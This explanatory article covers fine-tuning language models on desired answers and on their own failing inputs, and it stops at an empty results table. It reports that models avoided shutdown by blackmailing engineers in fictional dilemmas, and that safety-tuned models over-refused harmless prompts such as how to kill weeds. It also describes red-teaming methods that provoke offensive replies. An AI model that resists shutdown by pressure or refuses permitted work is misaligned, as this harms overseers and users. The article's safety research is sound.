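# Correcting harmful language model responses with examples of desired answers and training on failing inputs

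## What is a harmful first response, and how can examples correct it?

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. This teaches it grammar and facts, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model with only this training may insult people, invent facts or help with a fraud, and models with a good deal of later training still do so on some inputs.

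One remedy is to train the model further on desired-response examples (some papers say "demonstrations" or "exemplars"), which pair an input with the answer the developer wants. Some developers write examples across a whole subject, while others look for inputs on which the model fails and train on those. Both hope the model will also do better on inputs nobody wrote an example for.

### Why one question gets different answers

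The pieces of text, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Suppose a user asks a model, "My mother is 82 and often confused. How do I get her to sign the house over to me before my sister finds out?" The model gives probability 0.05 to the opening word "Before", which would lead to something like "Before anyone signs anything, your mother needs a lawyer of her own". Most of the remaining probability is on openings that lead to tips on timing and pressure. About one in twenty rollouts (sampled responses) then starts with the safe sentence. Someone who tries the question once will probably see a harmful answer, but might not.

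In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often models respond inconsistently to the same harmful request. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got more than one label. Some of this variation was only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single response matched the majority label of all twenty on 92.5% of requests. Larsen did not test larger models, which may be more consistent.

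A failing input is one that leads the model to give a harmful response at least some of the time, so one good answer does not show that an input is safe.

The *first response* is the model's reply before any filter, critique, rewriting or objection from the user. Many remedies don't change that reply. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) sorts the work on toxic output into content filters, better curation of training data, and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Ouyang and colleagues also list blocking certain words during generation and steering the output with a second model. Unlike fine-tuning, a filter doesn't change the model's probabilities. It may stop the advice about the mother's house from reaching the user, but anyone who runs the model without the filter still gets the advice. A developer can use both a filter and fine-tuning, but testing the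 filtered product then reveals little about the underlying model.

### What training on an example does

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning. For an input $x$ and a desired answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$, the training software computes a loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term depends on the probability the model assigned to the next token of the desired answer, given the input and the part of the answer already written. The logarithm is natural. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and an improbable token adds a lot. The software then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the sum, and repeats this over many examples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this stage of training, explains that developers use the same loss in the first, predictive stage. The later stage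 differs mainly in using different data and leaving the input tokens out of the loss, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

In the house example, the desired answer opens with "Before", which the model gives a probability of 0.05. That token adds −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.60, the token adds only 0.51, and about twelve rollouts in twenty start with the safe sentence, up from one. The token's effect on the we ​ights also shrinks as its probability rises, because the slope of the loss with respect to the token's raw score, from which the model computes the probability, is $p - 1$. The size of that slope falls from 0.95 to 0.40.

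Eight rollouts in twenty still begin some other way. Some of those may be fine. The loss rewards the wording of the example and has no term for its meaning, so a sensible answer that opens with "I'd be careful here" earns nothing. The other openings now share 0.40 of the probability where they used to share 0.95, and nothing in the loss singles out the harmful ones among them. (Preference training, which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, does supply that information.)

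Many experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds to it the product of two much smaller trained matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that it performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

### Two ways to choose the examples

Adding examples across a domain means choosing them by subject. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early use of this method, fine-tuning models on a small set of answers that reflected chosen values. Solaiman and Dennison asked writers for factually correct answers of 100 to 400 words, without anecdotes or the first person. Ouyang and colleagues began training OpenAI's InstructGPT with the same kind of step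 on a larger scale. Hired labellers wrote good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the labellers themselves. The prompts covered ordinary uses such as brainstorming, rewriting and summarising.

A developer working this way might never see the question about the mother's house. They would pick a subject, say money and ageing parents, and have writers answer a range of questions about it: how a power of attorney works, what to do when a parent can no longer follow a contract, and how siblings can divide the cost of care. They would then hope that the model takes the same approach to the house question.

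Training on failing inputs begins with sampling the model's own answers. If nineteen of twenty answers to the house question are harmful, the developer pairs the question with a good answer, trains the model on the pair and samples again. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) automated this procedure in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They scored each candidate prompt by how often a judge labelled the model's own rollouts harmful, kept the hardest prompts, and used the model's own safe rollouts as the desired answers. In the house example, the one good answer in twenty would become the training target. On two small Llama models, this method cut the harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1 and 3%. But over-refusal rose steeply, and the models declined most harmless requests that looked like attacks.

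Training on failing inputs is appealing partly because of how the loss works. If the model already gives a safe opening token a probability of 0.95, that token contributes only about 0.05 to the loss, so the model has little left to learn from it. When people write examples across a domain, much of their effort can go to inputs like that. Training on failures focuses on inputs the model gets wrong, but it covers only the failures someone has found, and it inherits any mistakes made by whoever decided which answers were failures.

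### Counting harmful responses

The usual measure is the harmful-response rate, the share of sampled responses that a judge labels harmful. When the inputs are adversarial, most papers call it the attack success rate. Names vary, so the definition is worth checking. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), which fine-tunes models on harmful questions paired with refusals, reports a "safety score" that is the proportion of questions with a harmful response, so lower is better.

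The judge may be a person, but for thousands of responses it is usually another model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one type of attack. A human annotator found 4.2% of one model's responses harmful and 5.0% of the other's, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-3 the safer model and OpenAI's moderation tool rated it the less safe one, though only the moderation tool's gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two disagreed because the HarmBench classifier missed some fake news stories and fake reviews, and the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

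The measured rate of harmful responses also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, counting a 3 or above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only a 5 gave 1.3%. There is no agreed standard for harm either. Of the 76 papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues' own human labels came from a single annotator, so they treat those labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

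Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic of judge error. Let the true harmful-response rate be $\alpha$. Let TPR be the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. On average,

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates can still be 0.60 for one system and 0.46 for the other if the judge flags 90% of the harmful and 30% of the harmless responses from the first, but 76% and 16% from the second. Fine-tuning can cause the same error, because a model often writes in a different style afterwards and the judge may be more or less accurate on the new style.

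False alarms make up a larger share of the judge's flags as a model improves. Suppose training brings the true rate of harmful responses down to 1%, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 3% of harmless ones. The measured rate is then 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flags are mistakes.

Papers also differ in what they count as one failure. Some draw a single response per input, while others draw many and count the input as failed if any response is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an input with a 1% chance of a harmful response per sample has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 samples, the number drawn in a study they examine. A before-and-after comparison is meaningful only if both measurements use the same number of samples per input.

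### What a good result can prove

If the developer trains on the house question and then asks it again, a good answer shows only that the model learned that item. A *held-out test* uses inputs that played no part in training or in choosing the method. Developers can easily break the second condition, for example by trying ten training recipes and keeping the one with the best test score. To keep training inputs out of the test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by user, so that no customer whose prompts were in the training set also appeared in the test set.

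A held-out input can still be very close to the training data. A question about a savings account instead of the house would be new, but only slightly different. An input is *out of distribution* when it differs in kind from the training examples, for instance in format, subject or setting. For example, the same scheme might appear in a task for an AI agent that has access to the mother's email. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A test made up of single questions from users would not include situations like these.

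The size of a test limits what a clean result can show. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives no harmful response in 100 independent trials. If its true rate of harmful responses were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 0.0295$. At the usual 95% confidence, the test therefore cannot exclude a true rate of about 3%. For $n$ clean trials, the bound is roughly $3/n$. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the standard formula for error bars gives an interval of zero width when a model passes every item, which wrongly implies certainty. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which avoid this problem.

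The 3% also assumes independent trials and a judge that misses nothing. Ten samples from each of ten questions make 100 responses, but they are much weaker evidence about a new question than single responses to 100 separate questions. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the search for harm was. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 responses that Wan and colleagues' annotator had labelled harmful. If a judge catches only 27 in 48 harmful responses and finds none in 100 trials, the true rate could still be about 5%. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials with no harmful responses detected by a perfect judge, or over 5,000 with that classifier.

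## How much do added examples of good answers improve a model?

A few dozen or a few hundred good answers can noticeably change how a model responds, at least to questions similar to those in the training set. Two early experiments measured this effect directly, but they are now mainly of historical interest because their models began with little or no training against harmful answers, while a chatbot in 2026 begins with much more. The most informative recent case is OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT answers people in distress. The reported gains are large, but it is harder to tell how much of them came from the examples.

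### Eighty examples for GPT-3

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, picked eight sensitive topics, including health, relationships, terrorism and political opinion, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On health, for instance, it should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment, and it should oppose unconventional remedies as substitutes for medicine. They then wrote questions, and a professional writer supplied answers that fitted the positions. The remaining steps were to fine-tune the model on these pairs, test it, and add examples where it was weak.

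The researchers went through this loop once. The first 70 questions covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy. Some, such as one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, had no obvious link to the eight topics. The other ten dealt with areas where the model had done badly, and for these the writer worked from an outline of what the answer should convey. For example, in answer to "What makes a person beautiful?", the writer explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

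OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) reports that the dataset was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's original training data. Training the largest model took two passes through the examples in batches of four, or only 40 weight updates.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. To check whether any well-written text would improve the answers, they also fine-tuned control models on 100 neutral passages, mostly encyclopedic or news-like. They then asked every model 40 new questions, five per topic, and sampled three answers to each. Three hired raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position on its topic. The Perspective API, an automated tool, estimated how likely a reader was to find each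 answer toxic.

At every size, the models trained on the 80 examples had better average ratings than the originals and lower toxicity scores. The control models' toxicity fell in between, so good prose alone helped a little. Larger models gained more. The 175-billion-parameter original had the highest toxicity score of any size, and its fine-tuned version had the lowest. These are the average ratings for that model:

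| Topic | Original | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

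Across the eight topics, the average rose from 2.88 to 3.92, or about one point on a five-point scale. Solaiman and Dennison report a significant improvement on every topic, but each figure in the table is based on only fifteen answers, so a gain of 0.21 is weak evidence of improvement.

An answer rated near 4 could still have serious faults. The paper includes answers chosen because their ratings were close to each model's average. When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a change of diet and disparaged oncologists, while the fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed the usual treatments. In another question, a child described sexual abuse by a teacher. The original model replied that it was not for the child to question the teacher. The fine-tuned model identified the behaviour as grooming and suggested people the child could tell, but it also said the child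 should be "very grateful" to have a choice.

Fine-tuning did little harm to the model's other abilities. Across 18 tests, most of them arithmetic, the fine-tuned model scored within about 1% of the original on 12. The largest drop was in six-digit addition, from 78.6% to 76.6%.

Solaiman and Dennison also found several new biases that they attribute to the fine-tuning. They had the models complete phrases about women, men, and various religious and racial groups, 800 times per phrase, and noted the most common descriptive word. For Muslims, that word was "Brotherhood" from the largest original model and "Heterosexual" from its fine-tuned version. One mid-sized fine-tuned model produced "Tomboy" for women, and two of the smaller ones still produced "Isil" and "Terrorism" for Muslims. A single word per group is a crude measure, and some of these results may be accidents of sampling.

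Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set, which is decent evidence that the model did more than memorise answers. But the test questions covered the same eight topics in the same question-and-answer form, and the same two researchers wrote both sets. The raters also scored the answers against the same positions that had guided the training examples. A model could therefore do well on this test and still respond badly to requests in another form or on another topic. OpenAI's summary of the work lists robustness to real users' prompts as an open question.

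### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

The PALMS models were all trained on the same 80 examples, so the experiment did not test how the effect grows with the number of examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction-following dataset. They used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on these mixtures. All three were open models that had been trained only to predict text.

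The safety examples began as questions that hired workers had written to provoke harmful replies from an Anthropic model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a safe response to each one, usually a refusal, and Bianchi and colleagues reviewed the responses by hand. GPT-3.5 Turbo also reworded the questions as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request to write a guide to doing so.

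Safety examples made up at most 9% of the training mixture. With batches of 128 examples, a typical batch held about three safety examples when the mixture contained 500 of them, and about twelve when it contained 2,000. PALMS trained only on desired answers, so the two experiments are hard to compare by counting examples.

Bianchi and colleagues built separate tests for separate risks:

- 100 malicious instructions and 100 harmful questions;
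- 178 instructions asking for hateful text, and 40 on controversial subjects such as immigration and vaccination;
- 100 pairs of instructions about physical safety, each with a dangerous and a harmless version;
- 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, from an early version of a test called XSTest;
- 50 ordinary Alpaca instructions kept out of training.

The researchers trained a judge model on human ratings of harm from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), used it to score the responses, and checked the results with OpenAI's moderation tool.

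Bianchi and colleagues read the first 50 responses to the malicious instructions from LLaMA 7B trained without any safety examples, and found 44 harmful. Harm scores began to fall with just 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. At 500, the average score on the malicious instructions was 1.22. The other two models followed a similar pattern. On the physical safety pairs, the models complied with fewer of the dangerous instructions as the number of safety examples rose.

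The judge, whose training data consisted entirely of attempts to provoke harm, also scored ordinary helpful answers as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues added 2,000 helpful conversations to the data and trained a second judge. This corrected the error, and the decline in harm scores remained.

Adding safety examples hardly changed LLaMA 7B's general ability. It scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, its score went from 79.7% to 79.3%. ChatGPT, used as a judge, chose the model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model 30% of the time with no safety examples and 33% with 2,000, a difference within the margin of error.

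Adding safety examples made the model worse at handling harmless prompts that sounded harmful. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B wrongly refused or rebuked the user on more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts, which included questions about where to shoot a photo and how to kill weeds. With only 50 prompts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, but the rate tended to rise as safety examples were added. The standard benchmarks did not detect this problem because they contain few questions about shooting or killing, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the extra examples did no harm.

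Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data held too few harmless requests that sound harmful. That seems plausible, because nearly every example containing the word "kill" would have ended in a refusal, and refusing whenever the word appears is an easy rule for a model to learn. The 20,000 ordinary instructions apparently did little to correct this, presumably because few of them used such words.

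The useful range in these experiments was around 500 to 1,000 safety examples. This range may not hold for other models, because Bianchi and colleagues did not test whether the number needed changes with model size. They also did not train any model on more than 2,000 safety examples.

### ChatGPT and users in distress

Refusals are easy to produce in bulk, but they are a poor answer to someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality. In these cases the developer needs to know what a good answer would be, and deciding that takes clinical judgement.

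OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, which went live on October 3, 2025. The update covered three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, OpenAI wrote what it calls a taxonomy, a detailed guide to good and bad responses. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed by writing ideal responses to prompts, rating or analysing responses from different models, or giving general advice. OpenAI then trained the model further and measured it against the guides.

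One published example of a desired answer responds to a user who writes in panic that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The answer acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, and goes through a short calming exercise. It then suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend and gives a crisis line. A judge can check each of these parts separately, whereas a refusal has essentially one part to check.

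OpenAI published three sets of results:

| Area | Estimated fall in undesired responses, real use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Acceptable responses on a hard test, August to October, automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

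The first column is the closest to what users experience and the hardest to check. OpenAI reports how much the rate fell, but not the rates before and after. It estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably when the conversations are this rare.

The clinicians' ratings are probably the best evidence of the three, because people with relevant training judged more than 1,800 responses. The reductions are also the smallest of the three. The ratings still call for caution because clinicians from the same network both wrote ideal answers and rated the results, and OpenAI does not say whether any individuals did both. The comparison is also with GPT-4o, an older model that differed from GPT-5 in far more than this update.

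On the automated test for psychosis and mania, unacceptable responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. The clinicians found a reduction of 39%. The automated test compared the October model with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians made a different comparison, so the two figures needn't agree. The automated judge may also have followed the written guide more literally than the clinicians did, which would tend to favour a model trained towards that guide.

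The choice of test conversations also affects the measured improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Such tests are useful for finding room to improve, but they exaggerate the difference between old and new models. A second model that was exactly as safe as the August one overall, but failed on different conversations, would still score better on a test made up of the August model's failures. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary use.

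Most of the older categories in the addendum changed much less. Acceptable responses to requests for self-harm instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, while those on extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 46% to 44%. The addendum doesn't test for over-refusal, which is an important omission given what happened to LLaMA. An over-cautious model might, for example, offer a crisis line to everyone who mentions a bad day.

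It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the example answers. OpenAI does not disclose how many examples it used or whether it used supervised fine-tuning, preference training or something else. It also changed the product during the same period by redirecting some sensitive conversations to safer models, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. For self-harm, it attributes the 65% fall to both the improved model and additional safeguards. The case therefore supports the broader process of defining good answers with experts, training towards them and measuring again, but it doesn't quantify the effect of adding a given number of examples.

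### How the gains have held up

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, reports that the next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse than the October model on the mental health and emotional reliance tests, though still better than the August one. Early measurements in real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. In 2026 OpenAI reported a similar decline in a voice model, GPT-Live-1. Compared with its predecessor, its acceptable responses fell from 88% to 82% on emotional reliance but rose from 89% to 96% on self-harm.

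Outside tests have had mixed results. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a study in which a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist role-played patients in conversations with GPT-5. When one of them claimed to be the next Einstein and to have made a discovery called "Digitospirit", the chatbot went along with it and offered to model related cryptocurrency investments. Role-play by two clinicians can uncover such failures, but it can't show how common they are.

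A much larger independent test came in August 2026 from Transluce, an organisation that studies AI behaviour. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users in crisis. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that over 30 clinical experts had helped define. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in 2 to 36%. Transluce also found almost no cases where the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

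These results suggest a real improvement across several companies, and they don't depend on any developer's own scoring. But like the clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o, they compare generations of models that differ in many ways, so they can't show how much the example answers contributed. The results also vary widely, from 2 to 36%. Chatbots may still be worse at helping users than at avoiding harm. Research reported by Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

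### Number, quality and coverage

The smallest useful number of examples depends on what they need to teach. Before settling on their dataset, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on increasing numbers of question-and-answer pairs. Punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 pairs. Those are largely matters of form, so roughly 60 pairs are enough to teach GPT-3 to write a tidy answer, but the result doesn't show how many it takes to teach good judgement about abuse or terrorism.

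They also suggested that as models grow exponentially, the number of examples needed for the same change might shrink linearly. Their results are consistent with this, because larger models improved more from the same 80 examples, but they didn't test it by varying both model size and the number of examples. Larger models also started with higher toxicity, so they had more room to improve on that measure.

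The quality of the example answers directly affects the model, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever they contain. In a first attempt at PALMS, one of the researchers wrote the answers. The model's output was about as good as her samples, which Solaiman and Dennison call substandard, and tended to be more biased. The researchers then hired a professional writer.

Bianchi and colleagues found something similar in MPT-7b-chat, an open chatbot whose training data included a large public set of Anthropic conversations. Many of the assistant's replies in that set are evasive, and Anthropic had advised against training chatbots on them. When MPT-7b-chat received malicious instructions, it often replied that it didn't understand the question and asked the user to rephrase. Its average harm score was 1.65, compared with 1.22 for LLaMA 7B with 500 safety examples. It had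 learned to be evasive, which is safer than complying but gives the user no information and invites another attempt.

Disagreement among experts limits how much better-written examples can help. When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether responses were desirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. More examples from the same clinicians won't resolve their disagreements, and if those disagreements go into the training data, the model will be trained on conflicting examples.

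The topics that the examples cover may matter more than the number or quality of the examples. In PALMS, the largest gain was on human characteristics, and two of the five corrective examples printed in the paper are about beauty and being likeable. None of the five is about terrorism or sexual activity, where the gains were smallest. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't print the other five corrective examples or any of the 70 broad ones. Terrorism also had the highest starting score, which may have left less room to improve, although health started almost as high and gained 1.36.

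Bianchi and colleagues tested whether safety examples need to cover different wordings of a request. They trained some models on examples worded as questions, some on the same requests worded as instructions, and some on an equal mix. The models trained only on questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than the others. The mix worked about as well as instructions alone. In the house example, a model trained only on questions could learn to handle "How do I get my mother to sign the house over?" and still comply with "Draft a letter that will persuade my mother to sign the house over."

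Wording also affected models trained without safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues turned hateful or controversial instructions into questions beginning "Do you think that". Even the model without safety training usually answered these acceptably, often by disagreeing with the premise. When instructed to argue for the same claim, it complied. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore a poor way to find out what it will write on request. The experiment relied mainly on one opening phrase, so it doesn't show how models respond to other phrasings.

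Much stronger models still showed the same gap between questions and tasks in 2026. Transluce found that many of the remaining failures arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would help with creative writing about suicide even when details in the conversation suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. The models had become far better at responding to users who openly say they are in crisis, but a request for help with a letter looks different, and the sign of danger may be in something the user wrote twenty messages earlier.

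Developers can extend the examples to include conversations where the risk becomes clear only gradually, as OpenAI describes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). On OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 safe responses in a hundred, or from 60 to 90. Training accounts for only part of those gains, because OpenAI also gave the model short notes about earlier warning signs to consult when risks were spread over several conversations.

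Wider coverage has to include harmless cases too, or the model may repeat LLaMA's mistake with weeds and photographs. Developers may be able to improve responses to both harmful and harmless requests at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra (2026) responds more safely to unsafe requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. Tests have also begun to cover more situations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that goes beyond emergencies to conversations about everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else.

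## How are a model's failures found and turned into training data?

Most methods for training a model on its own failing inputs follow the same loop:

1. Collect test inputs, or have a model write them.
2. Sample one or more responses to each input from the model under repair.
3. Have a judge label every response as harmful or acceptable.
4. Keep the inputs that drew harmful responses.
5. Attach a good answer to each of them.
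6. Fine-tune the model on these pairs.
7. Test the new model on fresh inputs, then return to step 1.

The loop repeats because fine-tuning changes the model, so an earlier list of its failures may be out of date. Published versions differ mostly in who writes the inputs and where the good answers come from. Some of the best-known versions stop before step 6 or retrain a filter instead of the chatbot.

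### Human testers

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the earliest versions of this process, which was used to improve a filter. The researchers trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to label messages as safe or offensive. They then asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would label as safe. A worker could earn up to five points per session, with two tries for each point. After collecting 1,000 messages that had fooled the classifier, the researchers retrained it and sent the new version back to the workers. They did this three times.

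The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the classifier became harder to fool. To find out whether any 3,000 offensive messages would have helped as much, the researchers collected a second set from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. They compared classifiers trained on each set by F1 score, which combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct (100 is perfect). On messages written to fool earlier versions, the classifier trained on such messages scored 67.6 and the other scored 41.8.

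About 18% of the ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with less than 3% in each adversarial round. Workers who couldn't get a swear word past the classifier instead used negation, figures of speech and remarks that only someone with the right background knowledge would find offensive.

The F1 comparison somewhat favors the adversarial method, because its training and test messages came from the same game. On the original Wikipedia comments, the repair also lowered the share of correct flags from 85% to 71%. The final classifier caught slightly more toxic comments than the first one, but it raised many more false alarms.

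In a fourth round, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The average score rose back to 2.89. Three rounds of single messages had not prepared the classifier for replies that are offensive only in context. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but cruel as a reply to "Should I hurt myself?"

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) applied the method to chatbots in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Crowdworkers talked to several bots, tried to provoke them into offensive replies, and marked each reply as acceptable or not. The researchers trained a new classifier on the resulting 5,784 conversations and used it to filter BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. Whenever the classifier flagged a message from the user or the bot, the system changed the subject. On 180 difficult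 test conversations, human judges found 94.4% of the filtered system's replies acceptable, compared with 55.0% for the chatbot alone. In ordinary conversation, the filtered system changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies.

The conversations from step 1 never went into the chatbot's own training, so its first responses were as bad as before. Xu and colleagues tried to improve those with different data. They ran two existing classifiers over the chatbot's usual training conversations and replaced the reply in each flagged exchange with an abrupt change of subject. The retrained chatbots gave acceptable replies 75.6% and 78.3% of the time, compared with 87.2% and 83.9% when the same two classifiers were used as filters. Training improved the first response, but by less than filtering improved the final output. The desired answer was also crude, since the retrained chatbot responded to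 a user's remark that women belong in the home by suggesting a chat about Piccadilly Circus.

### Models that write the tests

Human testers are slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind, to write test questions. They prompted it with the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and generated half a million questions. A chatbot based on the same model answered them, and a classifier trained on the conversations from Xu and colleagues flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

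Perez and colleagues used the failures they found to suggest repairs, such as deleting a joke about dyslexic people that appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data. They left retraining to future work. The 18,444 flagged answers are better understood as possible failures, because if the classifier wrongly flagged just 2% of inoffensive answers, more than half of its flags would be mistakes. The paper recommends a second check by people or other classifiers when false alarms are common.

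The researchers also trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive answers. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. Training on these questions would have taught the chatbot to handle only one topic. The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of a search unless someone also checks how varied they are.

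Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated the loop of finding failures and retraining the target model. They started with about 1,700 prompts written by people and two copies of LLaMA 65B, an attacker to write harmful prompts and a target to improve. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the target answered them. Two scoring models rated each answer for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target was trained on its answers that scored well for both.

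The helpfulness score was meant to exclude bare refusals. For example, one answer called a requested tweet a harmful stereotype and declined to help. It scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it didn't qualify.

MART differs from the loop above in its middle rounds, when the target gave only one answer per prompt. If that answer was harmful, there was no good answer to pair with the prompt, so the prompt went only to the attacker. The target trained instead on prompts it had just handled well, which closely resembled the ones it had failed on.

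This still worked. These are the shares of answers that the safety scorer rated as violations:

| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
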